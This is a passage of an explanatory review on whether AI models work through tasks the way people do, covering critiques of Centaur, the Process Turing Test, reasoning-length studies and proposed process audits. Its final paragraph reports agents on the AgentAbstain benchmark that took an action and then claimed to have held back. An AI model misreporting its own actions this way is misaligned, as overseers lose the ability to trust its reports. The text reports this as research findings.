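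Centaur's fit to human response times is weaker evidence than it looks that the model reaches its choices the way people do. People tend to take longer over a choice when they are less certain of it, which is known as Hick's law. Binz and colleagues measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, and found that this accounted for 58% of the variance in people's response times. The same measure accounted for 40% when taken from Llama and 38% when taken from the psychological models. (The *Nature* version has higher figures for all three.) *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* objects that the measure is calculated entirely from Centaur's predicted choices, so a model that predicted choices well would automatically do well on it. That seems right. Centaur's probabilities indicate which choices people find hard, but there is no sign that the model does more work on those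 choices.

### What the team claims for it

Binz and colleagues describe translating Centaur into a unified theory of cognition as the next step, and they do not claim to have explained how people think. As an example of how Centaur could help, they use an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability.

The team used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. The suggested explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The team turned this into a formal model and compared it with Centaur on AIC, where lower is better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the rule evidently missed some pattern in the choices. Among the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, the team found people going against the majority because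 a more reliable expert disagreed with it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell to 71.7.

In this use, Centaur only shows that some choices are predictable, and the claim about how people decide comes from a small model that anyone can read. This would be reasonable even if Centaur worked nothing like a person. Critics tend to accept that the project produced something useful. For example, *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but disputes that Centaur contributes to a theory of the mind.

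### Taking away the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur had learned shortcuts. For example, models trained on reading tests in which "all of the above" is often correct learn to choose it even when it is wrong. Xie and Zhu had found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur still did much better than the psychological models when its instructions lacked crucial information. But Centaur might have worked out the missing information from the rest of the document, so Liu and Ding altered the documents more drastically, using the four tasks on which Centaur had fitted people's behavior best.

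| Condition | What Centaur read | Centaur against the psychological models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The record of the trials | Better on all four tasks |
| False instructions | A rule to answer J every time, then the record of the trials | Better on all four tasks |
| Choices only | The keys pressed, and nothing else | Better on two of the four tasks |

Centaur also beat the original Llama on two of the four tasks when given no instructions or false ones. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They also report that Centaur did significantly better with the original documents than in any of the altered conditions, so it does make some use of the removed material.

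The choices-only result is the most damaging, but it mainly undermines the scoring. On two tasks, Centaur saw only people's choices, with nothing to show whether they were planting trees or gambling, and still predicted them better than a specialised model of the task. People have habits, such as repeating a key or alternating between keys, and the psychological models evidently miss some of them, so beating those models is a weaker achievement than it sounds. But this doesn't show that Centaur relies only on such habits when it has the whole document. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to chance when given only the choices. I see no reason why it should, since a person who understood the task perfectly could also notice that a participant keeps pressing J.

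The other two conditions have a similar problem. In one of the tasks, a typical line gives the shape of a tree, the key the participant pressed, the points they got and the points they would have got by choosing differently. Anyone could work out the task from a few such lines, without instructions. The false instruction is also a poor test, because the record that follows it shows the participant pressing other keys as well. Centaur is meant to predict what that participant will do, and the participant is plainly not following the instruction, so Centaur should ignore it. A fairer test would change the instructions for real people too. Researchers could ask one group to win as many points as possible and another to win as few as possible, then check whether Centaur's predictions differ between the groups in the same way, especially early on, before the record makes the goal clear.

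Binz and colleagues had not answered Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its article on the dispute. Their preprint contains a partial answer, since Centaur also predicted people's choices in tasks it had not been trained on, which Liu and Ding did not address. But a habit like repeating a key could also carry over to a new task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the wider programme, but enough to shift the burden of proof. His assessment is fair when applied to the claim that Centaur understands its instructions.

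### One task or 160

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that Centaur's range is an illusion. In their view, a model is general only if it does well on tasks that differ in structure. They define a task by its instructions, the agent's goals and the procedure the agent uses to carry it out. They then imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, who can accurately describe any experiment in these terms and tell whether two descriptions are identical.

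For every experiment, the demon writes that Centaur continues the text one token at a time. Only the opening text changes, so the demon would call any two of the 160 experiments identical (12,720 pairs in all). On this view, Centaur continues a story about someone who took part in an experiment and never takes part in one itself.

Orr and colleagues are right that Centaur's task differs from the participant's. A participant in a gambling game is trying to win points, while Centaur was trained to predict the participant's choices, including the bad ones.

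The conclusion that all 160 experiments are therefore one task is harder to accept, because it depends largely on how generally the demon describes them. Addition and logarithms would also be the same task if we said only that Pylyshyn's desk calculator reads the keys and displays a result. Centaur's network might process a text about gambling quite differently from a text about memory, but "continue the text" describes both. Predicting what someone will do can also require some of the same work that person does. For example, being able to find good chess moves helps in predicting a grandmaster's next move.

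*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises the more practical question of how to give people the same task as Centaur. Psych-101 includes data from 463 people on the Go/No-Go task, in which people press a key when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. The people saw the signals and had to react in time, but Centaur gets only a written record. The paper suggests that the simplest way to give people Centaur's version would be to show them 90% of the records and test them on the rest. An auditor could run that experiment to compare people and Centaur on the same task, but the people would have no signal to react to, so it would show how they predict other people's behaviour, not how they hold back from pressing a key.

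### Matching Centaur without its training

Da Pelo and colleagues developed LAPITHS, a framework for judging claims that a language model is humanlike. They tried to show that other systems could fit people's choices about as well as Centaur without training on Psych-101. They took five general-purpose models and added retrieval, in which software looks up relevant material in a file and puts it in the prompt. On the two-step task, where lower scores are better, Centaur scored 0.51 and the psychological model scored 0.61. With retrieval, Llama 4 Maverick came close to Centaur at 0.54. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 scored 0.55, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.56 and DeepSeek-R1 0.58, so all five did better than the psychological model.

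The file given to the models contained information that no participant had. For each trial, it listed where each rocket would go and which aliens would hand over treasure. When the researchers removed the outcomes of the current trial, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. So these systems did not match Centaur on equal terms. The comparison does show that a system can get a good score in a way that no participant could have, since people choose the rewarded option more often than chance and the file revealed which option that was.

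The scores are also rough. The researchers couldn't consistently get probabilities from the models, so for each of 300 decisions they asked for an answer 150 times and counted how often it matched the person's choice. They did this at temperature zero, a setting at which a model is supposed to always give its most probable answer. A model that assigns one option a 60% probability and the other 40% might then choose the first almost every time, so the counts needn't reflect its probabilities. The researchers also had to estimate the spread of Centaur's scores from a published confidence interval. They found no significant difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick (*p* ≈ 0.095), but that isn't evidence that the two are equal, and they treat the comparison, which covers only one task, as descriptive.

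### Scoring the design

LAPITHS also scores how a system is built, using the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto proposed in 2021. The scorer chooses a theory of how people do a task and lists the mechanisms it requires. Each mechanism *i* gets a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and a mark *sᵢ*, which is 1 if the system has the mechanism and 0 if it doesn't. The structural score is *S* = Σ*wᵢsᵢ*, the functional score is *F* = 1 − *S*, and the functional/structural ratio is

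*F* / (*S* + 0.01),

where the 0.01 is only there to prevent division by zero. A ratio above 1 means that the system mostly reproduces the function without the mechanisms.

For the two-step task, Da Pelo and colleagues use the standard theory that people combine model-free and model-based learning and hold information in a limited working memory.

| Required mechanism | Weight | Centaur's mark |
|---|---|---|
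| Updates its estimates after each reward | 1/3 | 0 |
| Plans with the odds of reaching each planet | 1/3 | 0 |
| Keeps information between the choice and the reward | 1/6 | 1 |
| Holds only about three or four items in memory | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur's structural score is therefore 1/6 (about 0.17), and its functional score is 5/6 (about 0.83). The ratio is 0.833 / 0.177 ≈ 4.72, which matches the published figure.

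The full grid also scores generality, where Centaur gets 0.37 because it can't see or move, and match to human performance, where it gets 0.96. Structure counts for half the total and the other two scores for a quarter each, which gives Centaur 0.42 overall. The accuracy formula perversely penalises any difference from a psychological model's score, so Centaur loses marks for predicting people better than that model does.

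Da Pelo and colleagues tried raising and lowering each weight by 30%. The ratio stayed between 3.46 and 6.97, so changes of this size don't alter the verdict. The verdict depends much more on the marks. If Centaur got a 1 for updating its estimates, its structural score would be 1/2 and its ratio would be 0.98, just below the threshold, which would reverse the verdict. If it also got a 1 for planning, the ratio would be about 0.2.

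Both of those marks are open to question. Centaur fails on updating because its weights stay fixed during the task. But in the psychological model that Da Pelo and colleagues use as their baseline, the parameters stay fixed during the task too. What changes is the estimate of how good each option is:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (reward − old estimate).

With a learning rate *α* of 0.2, the estimate for an alien rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the alien hands over treasure (a reward of 1). A language model could in principle keep such an estimate in its activations. Every forward pass takes in the record of the earlier trials, so the activations can change with each reward while the weights stay the same. One would have to look at Centaur's activations to find out whether it does this, because it could do so or not with frozen weights.

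The mark for planning has the same weakness. Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur a 0 because it produces its prediction in a single forward pass, without an explicit representation of the odds of reaching each planet. They infer this from the design, but a trained network may represent things nobody designed it to represent. Yes-or-no marks can also be too generous. Centaur gets full marks for keeping information between the choice and the reward, although it does so by having access to the whole transcript, which people lack.

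The score measures agreement with a particular theory of the human process, so its validity also depends on how accurate that theory is. A psychologist who thought that people decide by recalling a few similar past trials would write a different list, and a network that can attend to any earlier trial might do better on it.

Under Pylyshyn's standard, similarities elsewhere can't make up for a difference in functional architecture. Centaur's best-supported failure is that it lacks the human memory limit. People can hold only a few items in working memory, while Centaur can attend to anything in a document of about 32,000 tokens. If the human limit is part of the architecture, this difference alone rules out strong equivalence, even if Centaur plans and updates its estimates the way the theory says people do.

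## Errors, strategies and timing in laboratory tasks

Critics of Centaur mostly point to its design and training data, but an auditor can also give people and machines the same tasks and compare how they behave as they work. Psychologists have spent decades working out which parts of that behaviour to look at. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they make more mistakes when the word "red" appears in blue ink. In the digit span task, people repeat back a list of digits and tend to remember the first and last ones better than those in the middle. A machine could match people's average score on either task without showing the same pattern of mistakes.

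### The Process Turing Test

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Milena Rmus and colleagues combined 30 tasks, most of them classics of this kind, into what they call a Process Turing Test. The tasks cover memory, perception, planning and decision-making, and each takes less than a minute. They recruited 100 people online and kept the data from 97. They also ran three AI agents from 2025, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50 times each. On every trial, the agent received a screenshot and returned a structured action, such as the coordinates of a click, which software carried out in the browser.

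For each task, the team recorded one measure of output, such as accuracy or points, and usually several process measures from earlier research. In a gambling task, these include how often a player repeats a choice after winning and how often the player switches after losing. In a planning task, they include how much of the map the player inspects before the first move. The battery also contains CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. People and agents did about equally well on these (*p* = 0.77), but they clicked the tiles in noticeably different orders.

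For each task, the team then trained a random forest classifier to tell people from agents. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which classifies a run using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player switched after more than half of the losses. The team trained the forest on four fifths of the runs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths until every run had been tested.

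They scored the classifiers by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

On 13 of the 30 tasks, the team found no significant difference between the outputs of people and agents. Classifiers that used only the output had an average AUC of 0.55 on those tasks, and classifiers that used the process measures had 0.88. On the other 17 tasks, the averages were 0.80 for output and 0.87 for process. (The paper also gives 0.77 for output over all 30 tasks, which is hard to square with averages of 0.55 and 0.80.)

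### What the gap could come from

The gap between 0.88 and 0.55 comes partly from how the team chose the 13 tasks. They picked tasks where a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than scores in the other, found no significant difference in output between humans and agents. The test's statistic, divided by the number of possible human–agent pairs, equals the AUC of the raw scores, so they were picking tasks where output has an AUC near 0.5. On the 17 other tasks, process measures beat output by only 0.07. The 0.88 is still high, and the choice of tasks did not guarantee it.

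The classifiers also had more information when they used process measures. For the task of predicting the next item in a sequence, for instance, the process measures are the accuracy at each of five difficulty levels and the slope across them. These are still scores for right and wrong answers, but more detailed. A pattern of errors is legitimate evidence about process, but this comparison is between one summary number and several specific ones.

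A non-significant difference also doesn't show that two groups are the same. With 97 people and 150 agent runs, a standard test would miss a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations about two times in three. To test for sameness, researchers must first choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. Still, the typical difference on the 13 tasks was only 0.08 standard deviations, so the outputs were probably close on most of them.

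A more serious problem is that people and agents didn't do quite the same tasks. In one memory task, people saw coloured squares flash on the screen and then had to click where one of them had been. The agents' prompt refers to the squares and the empty canvas as "Image 1" and "Image 2", and an agent that can consult both pictures doesn't have to remember anything. In another task, players uncover numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher average. People were told that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered and that they should keep these deductions low. The prompt printed for agents doesn't mention deductions, although the screenshots may have shown them. The process measures for this task mostly depend on how many tiles a player uncovers, so an agent could differ from people simply because it had no reason to stop.

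The agents also worked from still screenshots, which Rmus and colleagues think explains many of their low scores on tasks with moving images. Relying on screenshots could also affect the process measures. When an agent clicks by returning coordinates rather than moving a hand, the spread of its clicks depends on how it reads positions from an image.

All 150 agent runs came from three models, and runs of the same model are likely to resemble each other. Each model appeared in both the training and the test runs, so the classifiers may have learned patterns specific to those three models. The AUC of 0.88 is therefore much better evidence of how well they would recognise another run of GPT-5 than of how well they would recognise a run of a model they weren't trained on.

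Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people from machines. This gives them an interest in finding a gap, but it also helps explain the design. Any reliable difference can be used to keep bots off a website, including one that comes from screenshots, whereas an auditor testing whether a machine thinks like a person has to rule such differences out.

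### Training a model to pass

The team also compared the agents with Centaur. Because Centaur reads only text, they used three tasks that are easy to put into words. One is the tile task. Another is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose repeatedly among four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players work out a hidden card-matching rule that changes without warning.

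For each process measure, the team calculated the absolute value of Cohen's *d*, which is the distance between a system's average and the human average in standard deviations. They then averaged these values across the measures in each task.

| System | Average | Wisconsin | Iowa | Tile task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
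| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 1.38 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0.48 | 3.32 | 1.15 |

Centaur was clearly the closest to people on average, so learning to predict people's choices did make its behaviour more like theirs. But Claude was closer than Centaur on the card-sorting task. The small Qwen model, which was not trained for these tasks, was closer on average than all three of the big agents. This may be only because Qwen chooses less consistently than they do, and people are inconsistent too. It seems very unlikely that Qwen works more like a person than GPT-5 does.

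A classifier for these three tasks labelled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, fewer than 8% of GPT-5's, and none of Claude's or Gemini's.

Rmus and colleagues then tried to close the gap by further training five open models of different sizes. They trained one group of versions to copy people's individual choices and another to match people on the process measures themselves. The average distance fell to 0.40 in the first group, about the same as Centaur's, and to 0.22 in the second. The classifier labelled 42% of the first group's runs as human and 66% of the second group's.

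The improvement hardly carried over to new measures or tasks. When the team scored the models on process measures left out of their training, the classifier labelled 39% of runs as human, against 34% for the models trained only on choices. When the team trained a model on one task and tested it on another, the figures were 20% and 17%.

The two scoring methods also give different results for which model is most humanlike. Among the models trained on process measures, the largest had the highest share of runs that passed as human (90.5%) but also the greatest distance from people (0.40). The smallest model had a distance of 0.06, but fewer of its runs passed (74%).

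Once researchers have published a process measure, developers can train a model to match it, and researchers can then infer very little else from the match. The classifier labelled 18% of the largest model's runs as human before this training and 90.5% afterwards, although the model was still a transformer with essentially the same functional architecture. An audit is therefore more informative if it includes measures that the developers didn't know about. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually inventing new tasks for this reason.

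### Inferring the rule behind a wrong answer

Researchers had to describe BUGGY's faulty subtraction rules by hand, which is impractical for tasks where people can go wrong in thousands of ways. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) use a language model to search for such rules instead.

Their tasks come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each puzzle the team starts with a short program that gives the correct answer. They show a language model this program along with somebody's wrong answer, and ask it to change a few lines so that the program would give that answer. They then run the altered program, and keep it only if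 it really does. (On larger grids they allow up to two wrong squares.)

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a simpler rule, which is to make the rightmost shape red. That rule works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so the people who gave this answer may have stopped checking too soon.

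After the team removed apparent slips and blank grids, the method found at least one program for 49% of 7,402 wrong attempts by people. The team also tested two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The method explained 51% to 63% of the errors made by Qwen3.5-27B and by GPT-OSS-120B at three settings of reasoning effort.

People and models made broadly similar mistakes. The most common for both was using the wrong feature of the puzzle, such as a shape's position instead of how often it occurs. Both also tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs for people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, but only by 5% when the team applied it to correct answers.

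The team also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors, using counts of the operations that each altered program had gained or lost. Their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.69, except for Qwen and for GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting, where it was between 0.57 and 0.63 and not reliably better than chance. Both of these models solve more puzzles than people do. These AUCs aren't comparable with the 0.88 in the Process Turing Test, because the classifiers covered only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models had made mistakes, and a count of operations is a crude description of a program.

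Other results suggest that the processes differ. Puzzles that are hard for people are only slightly more likely to be hard for models. The rank correlation between people's and models' success rates across puzzles was 0.30 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The correlation between versions of the models was higher, at 0.49 to 0.82.

LeGris and colleagues say that their programs represent the rule a solver may have applied, not how the solver found it. Even the rule is often uncertain, since the method typically found two different programs for the same wrong answer. The team tested the method on 148 errors they had created themselves, so they knew the type of each one. It identified the right type 76% of the time at best, partly because it often found a different program that gave the same answer. The team used one family of language models to write and classify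 the programs for both people and machines, which could make the two groups' mistakes look more similar than they are.

### Response times and the length of written reasoning

Sternberg drew his conclusions about memory from response times. A language model's running time depends largely on the hardware, so Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues counted the tokens in its chain of thought instead. Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of problem, and the November 2025 version in *PNAS* covers seven. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models used more tokens on problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took the least work for both, and ARC puzzles took the most.

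*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports how closely the number of tokens used by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tracked people's response times. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a kind of problem and was 0.97 between kinds. The second figure comes from only seven data points and mostly reflects that an ARC puzzle takes much more work than a sum. The correlation within a kind of problem is more informative, and it corresponds to about a third of the variation in people's times.

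Some of that could come from the length of the question, since a long question takes people longer to read and may also give a model more to restate. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed this effect statistically. He gave 120 people 40 short puzzles each, from a set of 160. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. Arthur chose these puzzles because nothing in their form shows which ones are hard.

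Puzzle length correlated with people's response times at 0.67. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlations between response times and the token counts of seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, and all were significant. Token counts therefore accounted for 5% to 30% of the variation that length left unexplained. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B on each puzzle raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so the length of a single chain of thought seems to be a noisy measure.

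Arthur asked DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, to think step by step and found a correlation of 0.20. This was not significantly lower than the 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, so it is unclear how much of the match depends on training a model to reason.

People and models also tended to fail on the same puzzles. People's answers were correct 82.5% of the time on puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 got right, compared with 47.8% on those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models reason about the puzzles and haven't memorised the answers. But people would score 50% by guessing between two options, so a score of 47.8% suggests that some of the official answers are debatable. A model that had learned how people usually read such stories would choose the same "wrong" option people do.

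### Why shared difficulty is enough

Two solvers can find the same problems hard while using different procedures. Suppose a pupil and a computer each multiply two *n*-digit numbers. The pupil uses long multiplication, which takes *n*² single-digit products. The computer adds up one shifted copy of the first number for each 1 in the binary form of the second, or roughly 1.7*n* copies on average. As *n* goes from one to six, the pupil's products rise from 1 to 36 and the computer's copies from about 2 to 10. The correlation between the two counts is about 0.98, higher than the figure for DeepSeek-R1 across kinds of problem.

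Arthur and Hu and Wang calculate their correlations from the logarithms of time and tokens. This is a sensible way to treat measurements that include a few very large values, but it discards some of the evidence an auditor needs. Since

log(*n*²) = 2 log *n*,

the correlation in the multiplication example would be a perfect 1. Pylyshyn's criterion of complexity equivalence is about how fast the work grows, and here it grows with the square of *n* for one solver and in proportion to *n* for the other. To test that criterion, one would have to compare the slopes, for example by checking whether a problem that takes people four times as long also takes a model four times as many tokens.

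Independent evidence suggests that the length of a chain of thought reflects difficulty in general. *Think Fast* (2026) compared how many reasoning tokens models use on a question with how often models get it right without written reasoning. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation was about −0.7, so it tended to write more on questions that models usually get wrong without written reasoning. If those questions also slow people down, token counts will rise with people's response times even if models and people use different procedures.

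Several critics have raised this objection to De Varda and colleagues' work, and Hu and Wang summarise the exchange. Dujmović compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that a model may write at length about "2 + 2 = ?", which suggests a trained habit of wordiness. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is at the rational level, not the algorithmic one. They argue that people and models put effort into the same problems, but leave open whether they follow the same steps.

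Hu and Wang tried to settle part of the dispute by varying the models' effort setting. They ran two versions of GPT-OSS on six kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation with people's times hardly changed. But the setting also hardly changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic, and Hu and Wang say in their methods that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative in that case. They still favor the explanation that training had already fixed how a model distributes its effort.

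Their results on arithmetic are more useful because they concern particular steps. When sums were written in numerals, people took longer on those that involved carrying, such as 27 + 15, than on those that didn't, such as 21 + 14. When sums were written in number words, the difference was not significant. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also wrote more when a sum in numerals involved carrying. Across four such contrasts, two formats, two models and three effort settings, the models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 cases. The effort settings made so little difference that there were closer to 16 independent cases than 48, but the pattern is still hard to explain as wordiness alone.

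Carrying is a step in column addition, so this result is some evidence that the model's written work follows the usual school method. The model likely learned that method from people's worked examples. The result does not show what the network computes to write each token.

A better test would use problems that are equally hard under one procedure but not under another. For a pupil using long multiplication, multiplying by 1,023 takes about as much work as multiplying by 1,024. In binary, 1,024 is a 1 followed by ten zeros and 1,023 is ten 1s in a row, so a computer that multiplies by shifting and adding needs one shifted copy of the other number for 1,024 and ten for 1,023. A solver that found 1,023 much harder would probably not be using long multiplication.

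### Changes from layer to layer

A model that answers immediately leaves no chain of thought to measure. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, instead examined how the model's prediction develops inside the network. They applied the conversion that normally follows the last layer to the activations at each layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token at that layer. They tested 18 language models and two image models on six kinds of task.

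Many people are tempted to say that the capital of Illinois is Chicago, but it is Springfield. On such questions about capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one by the end. The much smaller GPT-2 favoured the tempting city throughout, and the much larger Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct one throughout. Across the models, the final preference for the correct answer generally appeared in later layers when there was a tempting alternative. Temporary support for the wrong answer was also generally stronger, except in the tasks on logic and gender stereotypes.

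Hu and colleagues then used these changes to predict human behaviour, including accuracy, response time, how often people pressed backspace while typing an answer, and how far their mouse strayed towards the wrong option. Since a model's final answer already predicts some of this behaviour, they first fitted a regression with four properties of the final layer, such as its uncertainty and its confidence in the correct answer. They then tested whether adding one measure of change across the layers improved the prediction. It often did, whether the first regression used the properties of the final layer or those of a middle layer.

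That is a better control than most studies of this kind have. But the researchers tried many combinations of model, measure and task, and many of the measures explained almost none of the variation in people's behaviour. They also describe many of the regressions as improved when the Bayes factor was above 1, a threshold that even slight evidence for the larger regression would meet. Larger models were not consistently better at predicting people's behaviour, and on animal categories they were worse.

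Hu and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, and conclude that the same features of a question may help or hinder both people and models, which is shared difficulty again. Chicago is much more familiar than Springfield, so a reader and a network could both lean towards it at first and have nothing else in common. Layers also differ from time, because a person who hesitates takes longer to answer, while a forward pass goes through every layer whether the question is easy or hard.

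Researchers have made similar comparisons with eye movements. Richard Lewis of the University of Michigan studies how a transformer retrieves information about earlier words as it reads a sentence. Sutton's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* reports that the model's retrieval patterns predict how long people's eyes rest on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do this. The article gives no correlations and mentions no controls. Controls matter because people look longer at long, rare or unexpected words, and a network may also process such words differently for reasons unrelated to human memory.

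Studies also disagree about which layers best match eye movements. Hu and colleagues cite work by Kuribayashi and others in which early layers corresponded more closely to how long people look at a word, and later layers to slower brain signals. In *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective* (2023), the correlation with eye movements rose from the middle layers upwards. The two studies may have used different models and measures, so both results could be right. But if the best layer changes with the model or the measure, a match at one layer is weak evidence that that layer corresponds to a stage of human reading.

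## Scoring how a solver works through an open problem

The tasks in the Process Turing Test take less than a minute each, and the experimenter sets the goal. Richardson and colleagues are more interested in work like proving a theorem or painting a picture, which can take months and partly involves deciding what the problem is. Their proposal, which gave process audits their name, is to score how people and machines go about such work, using the same tasks and rubric for both. The paper is theoretical and reports no audit data, so nobody yet knows how people or machines would score.

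### The seven features

Richardson and colleagues describe a single cycle in which a solver tries something, meets resistance, rethinks the problem if necessary, and tries again. Their seven features are aspects of this cycle. For example, a historian might want to know why a medieval village emptied.

| Feature | What it means | What the historian does |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and learning from the failures | Drops the theory that plague killed everyone when she finds later tax payments |
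| Temporal extension | Coming back to the work on separate occasions and building on earlier ones | Returns after a month and reworks her timeline |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Recognising when there isn't enough to go on, and not settling too early | Declines to name a cause while ten years of records are missing |
| Feedback with the medium | Letting the material change the course of the work | Turns from deaths to rents after coming across an odd lease |
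| Value-laden framing | Judging which questions are worth asking | Decides that who owned the land matters more than the exact date |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering to other people, and reconsidering when they have a point | Rethinks her argument when a colleague disputes what she means by "abandoned" |
| Formative dimension | Changing as a practitioner through the work | Learns over the years to sense that a document is forged |

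Solvers can implement these features in very different ways. A honeybee swarm looking for a nest sends out scouts, which dance to recruit others to rival sites. The swarm settles on one site only as evidence builds up. A slime mould is a single cell with no nervous system, but it avoids ground it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there. Richardson and colleagues count both as cases of the cycle.

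This is also why they set Pylyshyn's standard aside. The basic operations of a brain and a transformer probably differ, so the two would fail the standard before anyone had looked at how either works on a problem. An auditor who wants to compare how the two approach problems needs another measure.

Richardson and colleagues propose four probes for this. In each one, the auditor scores a record of the whole course of the work.

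### An ill-posed problem

In the ill-posed problem probe, the auditor presents a problem that lacks the information needed to settle on a single answer, but words it as if there were one. The score depends on whether the solver notices this, considers other ways of framing the problem, and refrains from giving a confident answer.

Here is an invented example. A school tried two reading programmes. Pupils on programme A averaged 72 in the final test, and pupils on programme B averaged 68. Which programme should the school keep? A short rubric might look like this:

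| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Mentions nothing missing | Expresses a general doubt | Names a missing fact and how it could change the answer |
| Reframing | Takes the question as given | Mentions another way to see it | Works out what the other way would imply |
| Holding off | Gives a firm answer | Gives a firm answer with a caveat | Gives no answer, or one that depends on the missing fact |

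One invented solver, Ada, says:

> Programme A's average is four points higher, which is about 6% better. Other factors may matter too, but on these results the school should keep programme A.

The other invented solver, Ben, says:

> A is four points ahead. But did both groups start with the same average? If A's pupils started on 70 and B's on 60, then A added 2 points and B added 8. The choice also depends on the school's goal. If it mainly cares about the weakest readers, an average could hide how they did. I can't choose without the starting scores.

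Ada gets one point for her general doubt, none for reframing and one for her caveat, so she scores 2 out of 6. Ben scores 5 or 6, depending on whether his remark about the weakest readers earns one or two points for reframing.

Language models often behave more like Ada. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes a test of five models on nonsensical mathematics problems. The models declined to answer in only about a third of cases, and OpenAI's o3 "solved" 29% of the problems.

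A solver could do well on this probe without any judgement by asking for more information every time. This is a realistic worry because Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to help. The auditor therefore also needs a version of each problem that includes the missing facts, so that a good solver has to answer that version and hold off on answering the original.

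*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the benchmarks Richardson and colleagues cite for parts of their probes, uses this design to test when agents hold back. It has 263 pairs of tasks for agents with tools. In each pair, one task is sound and the other has a single flaw, such as a missing detail or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it carries out the sound task and refuses or asks about the flawed one. An agent that always acts scores 0%, as does one that always refuses. An agent that held back at random with probability *p* would, on average, get *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%.

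The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but only 59.1% of the flawed ones. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28% of pairs right. When the flaw emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had given the agent evidence of the flaw.

These results also support recording the whole run. In 2.6% of the runs on flawed tasks, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Scoring only the final message would have counted those runs as successes.

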